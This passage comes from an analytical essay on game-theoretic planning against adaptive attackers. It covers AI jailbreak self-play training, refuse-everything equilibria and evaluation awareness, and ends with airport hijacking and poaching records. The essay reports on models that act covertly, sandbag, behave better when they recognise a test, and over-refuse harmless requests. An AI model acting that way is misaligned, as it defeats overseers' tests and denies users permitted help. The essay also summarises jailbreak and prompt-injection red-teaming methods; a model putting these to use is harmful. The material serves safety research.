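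The same formula applies to the developer who put all ten units of effort on the app. An attempt through the API then does 100 units of harm and one through the app does 12. The calculation measures harm in hundreds of units and uses last year's split of 30 per cent API and 70 per cent app as the baseline. At *β* = −1, 51 per cent of attempts come through the API and the expected harm is 57 units per attempt. At *β* = −3, the API's share is 86 per cent and the expected harm is 87 units. A mild reaction, at about *β* = −0.4, is enough to make the all-app plan worse than the maximin plan, which has an expected harm of 45 units.

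Friendly reactions also change the best plan. Ortega and Legg tested a machine with four arms, and the arm with the highest average payoff was also the most predictable. When the machine was nearly indifferent, the best plan was mostly to pull that arm. When it was hostile, the best plan was to randomize among the arms. When it was sufficiently friendly, the best plan was to settle on an arm with a more variable payoff, because a machine can shift a variable payoff more easily. A planner who mistakes a friendly environment for an indifferent one therefore also loses some payoff.

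The dial's weakness is that it measures reactions only by whether they help or hurt the planner. Suppose the developer puts six units on the API and four on the app, and attackers want any success, regardless of how much harm it does. They choose the app, where 68 per cent of attempts succeed, compared with 52 per cent on the API. An attempt on the app does 41 units of harm on average, compared with 52 on the API, so the dial would treat these attackers as friendly. The fallible follower mentioned earlier, whose accuracy depends on *λ*, avoids this problem because it pursues its own payoffs, but the planner then has to know what those payoffs are.

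*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) combines best responses with the worst case. In the version for a single planner, with probability *ε* the opponent does whatever hurts the planner most, and otherwise it plays a best response. The planner plays a best response to that mixture. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium always exists, and that finding one is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

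One example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time, which gives the other an expected payoff of −0.1 whether they swerve or go straight. If *ε* is above 0.1, going straight is too dangerous and the planner should always swerve, which is also the maximin plan. But an opponent who knows this will always go straight, so the planner gets −1 every time.

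Ganzfried's other example is a security game with three targets. In the safe equilibrium, the planner uses the Nash plan if *ε* is below 0.31, the maximin plan if it is above 0.57, and a third plan in between. The planner does not need to estimate *ε* carefully, because the safe equilibrium gives the planner an expected payoff of −0.96 at every value of *ε*, and the maximin plan earns −0.96 whatever the attacker does. The Nash plan can earn as little as −3.06. The maximin plan is therefore safer in this game without lowering the expected payoff, as it was in Aumann's, whereas in Chicken caution does lower it.

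### Unknown payoffs and several equilibria

Ganzfried points out that an opponent who seems irrational may only have a different model of the game. For instance, an attacker may value a target more or less than the defender estimates. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that standard game theory assumes all players share the same beliefs about one another and know that they do, which is unrealistic when attackers conceal their aims. They also argue that equilibrium plans tend to be pessimistic and expensive, because opponents are often less ruthless or calculating than the theory assumes.

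Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, models the problem only from the defender's point of view. It separates three kinds of uncertainty. Chance determines whether a given attempt succeeds against a given defence. The defender is also unsure what the attacker wants, believes and can do, and whether the attacker decides by calculation, by habit or at random. The defender expresses the last two as probabilities. A computer draws possible attackers from these probabilities, works out what each would do under each defence, and counts the results to forecast attacks for every defence. The defender then picks the defence with the highest average payoff.

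In the two-route example, suppose the developer believes that half of all attempts come from people who keep to last year's habits and half from attackers who react. Of the second half, a quarter come from attackers who want to do as much harm as possible and three quarters from attackers who want any success. If the API gets slightly more than five units, the harm-seekers use the API, the others who react use the app, and expected harm is 42.6 per attempt. With less than five units on the API, everyone who reacts goes there. Beyond slightly more than five, each extra unit prevents less harm on the API than it allows on the app. The best plan is therefore an almost even split, which lowers expected harm by 2.4 per attempt compared with the maximin plan. The maximin plan is still better if every attacker seeks harm.

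This method answers Brown and Cox's complaint about risk assessment for terrorism, since it estimates separate odds for each plan. It is closer to game theory than its name suggests. Banks and colleagues show that when attackers see the defence before they act, the method gives the same plan as a leader-follower game with several types of attacker in known proportions. The method adds a way to estimate those proportions.

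When attackers can't see the defence, the defender has to guess what defence they expect, which may depend on what they think the defender expects them to do. Banks and colleagues handle this regress by assigning players levels of reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. They cite studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, and suggest stopping where the defender's information runs out and assuming as little as possible about the remaining unknowns. They acknowledge that every version of this approach takes significant effort, and that the attacker's likely choice is the hardest quantity to estimate.

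Even players who know all the payoffs may not know which equilibrium to expect. The game between the two laboratories that could hold back or release immediately had two equilibria, one of them better for both laboratories. Banks and colleagues note that there is no clear criterion for choosing among equilibria, and that two players may each follow a different equilibrium. An equilibrium can also be useless, as when a chatbot refuses every request.

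Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, simulated a game much like the one between the laboratories. Each player got 2 if both cooperated, 1 if it refused to cooperate, and 0 if it cooperated alone. Two programs that learned only from their own rewards swung between mutual cooperation and mutual refusal. When one of them instead responded to a count of its opponent's past moves, both settled on cooperation.

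In repeated games of Chicken, however, a more adaptive learning program exploited the one that counted. The counting program's successor, which assumed that its opponent was counting too, came out ahead. These were small simulations with thousands of rounds. Two laboratories would have only a handful of major releases from which to judge each other, and might change their minds between releases.

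### Moves missing from the model

All these methods require a list of what the other side can do. Suppose the developer in the two-route example has overlooked a partner company's product that embeds the chatbot, where an unprotected attempt does 80 units of harm. The maximin plan was meant to limit harm to 45 units, but attackers who find the third route do 80. If the developer had known about this route, and each unit of effort there also lowered the chance of success by 8 percentage points, the best plan would have put about 5.5 units of effort on the API, 0.8 on the app and 3.7 on the partner's product, limiting harm to about 56 on each route.

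None of the refinements above would have found the third route. On Ortega and Legg's dial, a move with a baseline probability of zero stays at zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The hostile opponent in a safe equilibrium chooses the worst move from the same list. In the procedure that Banks and colleagues set out, adversarial risk analysis begins by identifying what the attacker may do and which parts of the system are within reach. This at least makes listing the moves an explicit task, for which they recommend a security assessment.

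One proposal for forecasting from past attacks is to start each possible move with a small imaginary count. If the logs show 300 attempts through the API and 700 through the app, and every route starts with a count of one, an unused third route gets a probability of 1 in 1,003. The developer could add an entry called "anything else" in the same way. But to decide how much effort to spend on unlisted attacks, the developer would need to know how much harm they would do and which safeguards would prevent them.

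Planning for a second move may help more. Banks and colleagues describe games in which the defender acts, the attacker responds, and the defender acts again. If the developer can shift its effort as soon as it notices attacks through the partner's product, the harm per attempt falls from 80 to 56. The value of this second move depends on how fast the developer notices the attacks and how easily it can shift its effort, and a model where each side moves once includes neither factor.

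### Responses that unfold over time

An equilibrium describes where behaviour can settle, but not whether or how quickly it gets there. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a developer sets a filter's strictness *s* between 0 and 1. As the filter gets stricter, some malicious users give up, so the amount of attempted misuse is 1 − 0.8*s*. The filter lets through a share 1 − *s* of these attempts. It also blocks honest users, which adds a loss of *s*²/2. The total loss is therefore (1 − 0.8*s*)(1 − *s*) + *s*²/2.

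Developers commonly re-tune the filter every month to the previous month's misuse. If misuse was *m*, the developer minimises *m*(1 − *s*) + *s*²/2 by setting the strictness *s* to *m*. Starting without a filter, the developer sees misuse of 1 and sets the strictness to 1. Misuse drops to 0.2, so the developer relaxes the filter to 0.2, and misuse rises to 0.84. The strictness eventually settles near 0.56, with a loss of 0.40. Its distance from that value shrinks by a fifth each month, so about a tenth of the original distance remains after ten months.

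Perdomo and colleagues call such a setting performatively stable because it is the best one for the data it produces, but it isn't the best overall. A developer who anticipates the response minimises the whole expression and sets the strictness to 0.69, for a loss of 0.38. Re-tuning treats each month's misuse as fixed, so it ignores the benefit of deterring next month's. Perdomo and colleagues show that when people best-respond to the model, the setting that anticipates them is exactly the leader's choice in a leader-follower game.

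They prove that re-tuning converges if the response is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. In the filter example, misuse must fall by less than one unit for each unit of strictness. It falls by 0.8, so the condition holds. If it fell by 1.2 instead, down to a minimum of zero, the developer would alternate each month between a full filter and no filter. A full filter would eliminate misuse, the developer would then remove the filter, and misuse would return.

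Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal settings are close together when the response is weak and the loss has suitable properties. Their bound on the distance can be loose. For this filter the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because settings range only from 0 to 1. The actual distance is 0.14.

The two can also be much further apart. In a toy example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), re-tuning settles on the worst choice available. The same can happen when users report faults only if the developer acts on reports. Suppose a developer spends effort *x* on reports, at a cost of *x*²/2, users send 0.8*x* reports, and the benefit is effort times reports. Full effort (*x* = 1) gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. But if the developer starts there and matches its effort each month to the previous month's reports, its effort drops to 0.8, then 0.64, and keeps falling towards 0, where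 it gains nothing. At that point it receives no reports, so it sees no benefit in reading them.

Several remedies make re-tuning settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes one, a penalty for large changes. If the filter moves only halfway to its new setting each month, it settles even when misuse falls by 1.2 per unit of strictness. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that re-tuning on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. In the filter example, averaging the last two months' misuse is enough. But both remedies lead to the stable setting, where the loss in this steeper case is 0.35. Anticipating the response would reduce it to 0.29.

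To anticipate the response, the developer has to know how misuse changes with the filter's setting. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, points out that performative prediction doesn't model what the people responding want, and instead assumes that their behaviour shifts smoothly as the model changes. This avoids the problem of unknown payoffs and part of the problem of missing moves, because the developer only needs the total amount of misuse at each setting, whatever methods produced it. If misuse changes linearly with the setting, the developer can estimate the relationship from one month at each of two settings. But it must still be able to measure misuse that gets past the filter, which is the kind it is least likely to see.

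Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always draws the same response, however long it has been in use. This fails if attackers learn. Suppose after a year they have found ways around the filter, so that misuse is 1 − 0.4*s* instead of 1 − 0.8*s*. At a strictness of 0.69, misuse rises from 0.45 to 0.72 and the loss from 0.38 to 0.46. Changing the strictness would then lower the loss by less than 0.01.

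## Experiments: attackers that learn and AI systems that recognise tests

In the filter example, attackers took a year to find ways around the safeguard. Researchers can watch the same process in days if a computer program plays the attacker. Most tests of safeguards leave this process out. The tester runs the safeguard against a benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests, and reports the share that get through. Because the list is fixed, the results don't show how attackers would adapt to the safeguard.

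Such a figure can mislead even if attackers learn nothing. Suppose a safeguard stops 98 per cent of the listed requests, and each new attempt by a malicious user independently has a 2 per cent chance of success. By the 35th attempt, the chance of at least one success is above 50 per cent. An attacker who learns from failures needs fewer attempts.

### Three defences in the game of Go

The board game Go should favour the defender, because Go programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program can become harder to trick without playing worse in ordinary games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Other researchers had already trained an opponent that played badly by normal standards but beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games. This opponent led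 KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that human amateurs easily learn to see.

KataGo's developer had responded by adding positions from such games to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the new version, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. This took 8 per cent as much computing power as the defensive training. Another new opponent won 91 per cent of its games by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings.

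For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The final program lost a few per cent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. But the opponent from the last round, which had used about a quarter as much computing power in total, beat it in 90 per cent of games. A fresh opponent, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81 per cent with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type, but ring attacks beat that network too.

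A tester who used known opponents would have judged the program from the ninth round nearly safe. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the program seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes rings vulnerable.

The nine rounds did make attacks harder in some conditions. When KataGo searched much further ahead before each move, the last opponent's win rate fell from 90 to 42 per cent. The opponents also had the advantage of training against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not adapt to them.

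*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published language-model defences against attacks adapted to them, and the attacks got past most of the defences.

### Training against an opponent that learns

Developers can also include a learning opponent in safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score.

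In each round, the attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to make the defender more likely to misjudge it. The defender receives only the rewritten request and answers it. A separate judge model labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender scores for giving a harmless answer and for refusing only when the request is harmful. The attacker's score in this part of the game is the negative of the defender's, so it can win either by drawing out a harmful answer or by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request.

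Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared this method with training against a fixed set of attacks on the largest model.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained against a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests that succeed, WildJailbreak benchmark | 74% | 51% | 37% |
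| Disguised harmful requests that succeed, DAN benchmark | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o in general conversation | 37% | 36% | 38% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon handled them almost perfectly, but did much worse on WildJailbreak than the defender trained against a learning attacker. Training against a learning attacker made no difference on DAN. All the trained versions in the table were also trained on ordinary conversation. Without that, the conversational win rate of the model trained against a learning attacker fell to 21 per cent.

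Attackers also learn more varied tactics against a defender that changes. When the researchers trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used a single tactic. When they trained the two together, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. A company that trains an attacker once against last year's model may therefore get many nearly identical attacks.

The headline figures for this work are more favourable than its typical results. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) reported up to 95 per cent fewer harmful outputs and only 5 per cent more refusals. The 95 per cent reduction matches Llama 3.1 8B's results on undisguised harmful requests, where the success rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the same model's rate fell from 68 to 21 per cent. Its rate of answering harmless requests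 that look suspicious fell from 98 to 94 per cent, in line with Jaques's figure. But for a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed first, that rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models against three automated attackers that revise their attempts. After training, the attackers' success rates were on average 31 per cent lower. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, an attacker that works over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent before training.

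### Separate players with different aims

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, developed at Meta, therefore trains two separate models instead of one. They also object to zero-sum scoring, because the attacker can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe alternative to a harmful one.

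In AdvGame, the attacker instead scores when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Gibberish earns no score, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the defender can do badly without the attacker doing well. Paulus and colleagues also replace numerical scores with a judge that compares two outputs, which they consider more reliable. The table gives results for one of their variants.

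| | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: success of an attacker that revises readable requests | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: success of an attacker that uses unreadable text | 62% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: success of an attacker that revises readable requests | 43% | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | 99% | 73% | 70% |

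AdvGame's large advantage is limited to readable attacks. A penalty in its training keeps the attacker's requests close to ordinary language, and Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable text to separate filters. Training against such an attacker gives no practice against the attacks it is kept from making, and AdvGame was no better than Self-RedTeam against unreadable ones.

The last row also shows how much the loss of helpfulness from safety training can vary between studies. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam from the public code and found that it answered 73 per cent of the harmless requests. Liu and colleagues had reported 94 per cent for their version on the same benchmark. The two teams used different judges, so the gap may come from the training, the scoring or both.

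### The guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. The proof scores an unsafe answer as −1 for the defender and a safe one as 0 or more. If the defender answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time. At equilibrium the attacker already does as well as it can, so the defender would average −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would not be playing a best response, as an equilibrium requires.

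The safety result holds only if refusing always counts as safe and the players reach the equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. "Safe" means only that the judge model would accept the answer, so the result doesn't rule out harmful answers that the judge misclassifies. The scores used in training also include extra terms, for instance to keep the attacker's rewritten request faithful to the original. Liu and colleagues interpret these terms as limits on what each side may do, and under that interpretation the result covers only attackers who stay within the limits.

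The trained models are still far from equilibrium on the benchmarks. At equilibrium the judge would find no harmful answers to any request, but the 14-billion-parameter model failed on 37 per cent of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. During training, the defenders answered nearly all of their own attacker's requests harmlessly. A model can therefore seem fully trained against the opponent it trained with while other opponents still often succeed, as in Go.

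*MAGIC* (2026) derives the same guarantee from a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender must answer every possible request as well as it can, including requests the attacker never sends. *DACE* (2026), which builds on that game, describes two ways real training departs from the ideal. The attacker settles on a few high-scoring kinds of attack, and the defender forgets attacks it learned to resist earlier. DACE therefore rewards variety in attacks and trains the defender again on stored past attacks. The Go programs didn't forget earlier attacks, because their training data still included games from every earlier round.

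For AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium in which the defender's best answer to a request does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. In principle, the defender could learn this answer for every request without an attacker. But nobody can train a model on every request, so the attacker helps by finding those on which the defender still fails.

### Refusing everything

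The equilibrium in Liu and colleagues' theorem can be useless. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the game scores only harmful requests, a defender that refuses everything is in equilibrium with any attacker. The defender's payoff is always 0, the highest possible, so it cannot gain by changing. The attacker cannot gain either, because nothing it sends will get an answer. The proof extends an earlier result in *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) to whole conversations. Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, two members of the Self-RedTeam team, are co-authors of *Reflections and Fragments*.

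This is consistent with the safety theorem, because a model that refuses everything answers every request safely. But it means that convergence to an equilibrium would not show that training had produced a usable model.

Self-RedTeam's practical design avoids this problem by including harmless requests. Suppose the defender gets one point for a harmless answer and one for correctly choosing whether to refuse, and loses a point for each failure. If it refuses everything, the attacker's best response is to send only harmless requests. Each refusal then scores 1 − 1 = 0, while a helpful answer would score 2. Refusing everything is therefore no longer a best response, provided the defender can tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

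That condition fails when harm depends on the rest of the conversation. Suppose a question is innocent in most conversations but completes something harmful in a few. A defender that sees only the latest message has to answer it with the same probability in both cases. If it answers half the time, it fails in half of the harmful conversations, so it can avoid failure only by never answering. La Malfa and colleagues prove that looking back over a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the revealing information may be older.

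Their repair has two parts. First, the defender keeps a running record, which they call a "watchman", of whatever bears on whether the next answer is safe. Second, the developer now looks for the defender that is most helpful to harmless users in the worst case, among those that never fail. Refusing everything satisfies the safety requirement but scores zero for helpfulness, so any defender that avoids failure and gives useful answers beats it.

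With an exact watchman, a defender can avoid all failures and still be helpful under certain conditions. The most demanding is that wherever a harmless user needs an answer, that answer is safe to give. A student and a malicious user can have word-for-word the same conversation, and the defender must then refuse both. The repaired objective puts zero failures before everything else, so it requires this refusal even if there are a million students for each malicious user. A developer who would accept some risk to help the students needs to assign failure a finite penalty, which the formulation leaves out.

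The record need not be large. A computer needs only 20 bits to track which of 20 relevant pieces have appeared, even though there are about a million possible combinations. Judging whether an answer completes a harmful whole may be harder, and real watchmen will make mistakes. La Malfa and colleagues show that with *N* turns and a miss rate of at most *δ* in any situation, the chance of failure is at most *Nδ*, or 20 per cent for 20 turns and a 1 per cent miss rate. An average miss rate from typical conversations would not support this limit, because attackers can seek out the rare situations in which the watchman misses.

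The researchers trained small add-on sets of parameters for attacker and defender on top of three language models, using conversations of several turns. On harmful goals held out from training, an untrained attacker succeeded 17 per cent of the time against the original Qwen3.6 and 8 per cent against the trained version. For Gemma 4, the rate fell from 63 to 49 per cent. Trained attackers succeeded more often than untrained ones against the original models, at 29 per cent for Qwen3.6 and 74 per cent for Gemma 4.

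Refusals of harmless requests on WildJailbreak also rose, from 1.4 to 6.7 per cent for Qwen3.6 and from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent for Gemma 4. Safety improved on average, but on another benchmark Qwen3.6's failure rate on requests about drugs and similar substances rose from 6 to 18 per cent. These headline results pair each trained role with an untrained opponent, so they measure how much training helps but not how the defender would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

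### How developers use learning attackers

OpenAI has used this kind of training on a released model, GPT-5.6. *GPT‑Red* describes an automated attacker that the company used to train the model to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. OpenAI's recent models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness benchmarks, but earlier models proved highly vulnerable to the trained attacker. By the company's own account, the training made GPT-5.6 much more robust, but this account covers only one type of attack.

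Developers can also keep searching for attacks after release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for attacks that work across many requests. OpenAI plans to continue the search during deployment, and to reproduce, fix and retest the weaknesses that people report. The frozen Go programs were not updated in response to attacks. OpenAI's count of GPU hours doesn't measure how quickly repairs follow attacks.

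### Do models recognise tests?

A deployed model can also react to the test itself, as in the formal evaluation game. Experiments can check whether models recognise tests and whether this changes their behaviour.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measures how well models can tell tests from real use, based on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. The researchers asked models directly whether they were looking at a test, and a model that can answer this when asked may not think about it during its work.

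OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied spontaneous recognition of tests in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. After they trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against such actions before acting, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

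The models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the edited reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it didn't. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since tasks that look like tests may also differ in other ways. But a model that continues from edited reasoning may behave differently from one that reached the same thought by itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI conclude that awareness may account for part of the improvement.

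Models can also become more aware of being tested when their training does not target safety. In one training run focused on capabilities, the rate at which the model's reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The rise was a by-product of capabilities training, so a developer could not avoid it by leaving out safety training.

A rough calculation shows how much such awareness could distort a test. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. The measured rate of covert action would then be 79.4 per cent of the rate in real use, so the real rate would be about a quarter higher than the measured one. For awareness to account for o3's entire fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent, the model would have to recognise about 97 per cent of the tests after training and still act covertly in 13 per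 cent of the rest. Awareness therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, unless the model recognises tests far more often than it mentions them, which counts of written remarks cannot rule out.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an approach that depends less on such remarks. Researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This adds to the evidence that models can behave better when they recognise a test, although the suppression may have had other effects too.

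More realistic tests should make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Researchers at OpenAI have built tests from past user conversations by letting a newer model write the next reply, and reported in late 2025 that these were harder for models to distinguish from real use than conventional tests were. The method is harder to apply when a model acts on files and websites, because the tester has to simulate how those respond. Past conversations will also contain few of the rare, high-stakes opportunities that a misaligned system might wait for. If a model mentions testing less often in a more realistic test, the developer still has to find out whether it took the test for real use or suspected a test without saying so.

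### Simulated attackers and real users

The attackers in these experiments differ from real malicious users in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. A simulated attacker can make thousands of attempts without losing its account, and it gets immediate feedback from a judge on whether each one succeeded. Real malicious users often can't tell whether an answer would work, but they may have skills, tools or other people's discoveries that the simulation lacks.

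The experimenters also choose the attacker's goal and which model it attacks. None of the simulated attackers can give up or move to a competitor's model. A safeguard that halves the success rate in the laboratory could stop half of all misuse or send many of the failed users to another model, and the experiment would look the same in both cases.

Harmful requests also make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of Self-RedTeam's training set, where they are half the total. If 1,000 of a million conversations were malicious and Gemma 4's results on WildJailbreak carried over, training would prevent 59 successful attempts and cause about 105,000 more refusals of harmless requests. Ordinary requests probably lead to fewer mistaken refusals than those in a safety benchmark, but even a twentieth of that increase would mean about 5,200 new refusals, or nearly 90 for each successful attempt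 prevented. Some of those users would reword their requests and others would leave, and a developer can learn how many do each only from records of real use.

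## Field records: how attackers responded to new defences

Most AI safeguards are only a few years old, and developers change them and the underlying models so often that attackers' responses are hard to isolate. Airports and wildlife parks have longer records.

### Metal detectors at airports

From 5 January 1973, US airlines had to search all passengers and their carry-on luggage for weapons. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), Landes asked whether this and other measures had deterred hijackers. His hijacking counts include failed attempts.

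| Period | Hijackings of US airliners | Hijackings elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–1976 | 11 | 56 |

After 1972 the yearly average number of hijackings fell by 89 per cent for US airliners and by 60 per cent elsewhere. Landes used hijackings abroad to test some observers' view that hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have faded anyway. He estimated that half as many hijackings abroad in 1968–1972 would have meant 15 to 19 per cent fewer in the United States, while catching 80 per cent of US hijackers in those years instead of 45 per cent would have meant 55 to 63 per cent fewer. US arrests and sentences did not predict hijackings abroad, though they should have if their link with US hijackings were a coincidence.

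The fall in hijackings is hard to credit to the searches alone, because the United States and Cuba agreed on 15 February 1973 to extradite or punish hijackers, and both measures begin in the same quarter in Landes's data. The treaty probably mattered less than the searches, because the share of hijackers heading for Cuba had already fallen from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, as Americans learned how Cuba treated hijackers.

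Hijackers also responded to one another. In late 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom, and nobody had found him when Landes wrote. Seventeen people then tried similar schemes, and the authorities captured or killed all of them. A change to the aircraft's rear doors also made jumping far more dangerous. These attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, before the universal searches began. A model in which each attacker responds only to the defence would not predict these imitators.

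Landes's counts could not show whether would-be hijackers turned to other crimes. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such shifts in quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression with intervention analysis, which predicts the number of attacks of each kind in a quarter from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters, then estimates how much each number changed after a policy began.

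After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Hijackers and kidnappers both want hostages to bargain with, so one crime can replace the other. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation about a similar effect at US embassies, where fortifying the buildings reduced attacks on them, but assassinations of officials and military personnel outside them increased. The 1993 study also found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together, so a defence against one can also reduce another.

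### How complete was the displacement?

In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders says that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, leaving the total unchanged. A pooled analysis also suggests that attackers switched methods. For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications and found only seven sufficiently rigorous evaluations, apart from three medical studies. Five covered airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports the pooled estimates as about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. Each change was statistically significant, but the effect on all attacks together was not.

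These figures are weaker evidence of complete displacement than they appear. A total that doesn't differ significantly from zero is also compatible with partial displacement or a net increase. The five studies are also not independent, because four use versions of the same chronology of terrorist incidents, and Enders and Sandler wrote three of those four.

Other researchers have confirmed the fall in hijackings more clearly than the rise in other attacks. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, used a different method, estimating how the chance of a new attempt changed over time, and found that attempts became less likely once metal detectors and checkpoint police made arrest more certain. *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, from START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings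 but did not work against other types of attack. This would be consistent with the detectors protecting aircraft without leading attackers to switch to other types of attack.

Counting incidents also gives a hijacking with a hundred passengers the same weight as the kidnapping of one diplomat. Attackers who switch methods have presumably moved to one they liked less, since they chose the old one when it was available. This suggests the defence left them worse off even if the number of attacks stayed the same, but their second choice may harm victims as much or more.

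Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) survey the research since 2001 in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* and conclude that many counter-terrorism policies shifted attacks elsewhere or provoked a backlash. They blame governments for relying too much on defences that deflect attacks. A government that protects only its own territory may push attacks towards a less protected country.

### Patrols planned as games

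Leader-follower games have been used most for patrols, which can vary, unlike fixed and visible defences such as metal detectors. Besides Los Angeles International Airport, Kim and colleagues list the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard among the agencies that have used these games to plan patrols.

Kim and colleagues cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government but give no estimate of attacks prevented. That number would be hard to estimate because terrorists rarely attack any particular airport. Years without an attack could mean that the patrols deterred attackers or that there were none to deter.

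Poaching happens often enough to count. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) predicts where poachers will strike, then uses a game-theoretic model to plan ranger patrols. *AI for Social Impact*, a 2020 overview by PAWS's developers, describes several field tests and counts the first as a success. In that test, rangers visited two areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda that PAWS had rated as hotspots but that patrols seldom reached. An eight-month test followed in 27 areas, some with high and some with low predicted threat. In Malaysia, rangers using the patrol planner found multiple signs of human and animal activity.

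These tests mostly check the system's predictions of where snares are. If rangers find more snares in the places it predicts, it has located existing snares, but poachers may move once rangers patrol there regularly. The same caution applies to *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019), which reports that patrols planned to account for uncertainty in the predictions detect 30 per cent more snares on average. Finding more snares protects animals directly, whether or not it deters poachers.

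### Poachers who reason imperfectly

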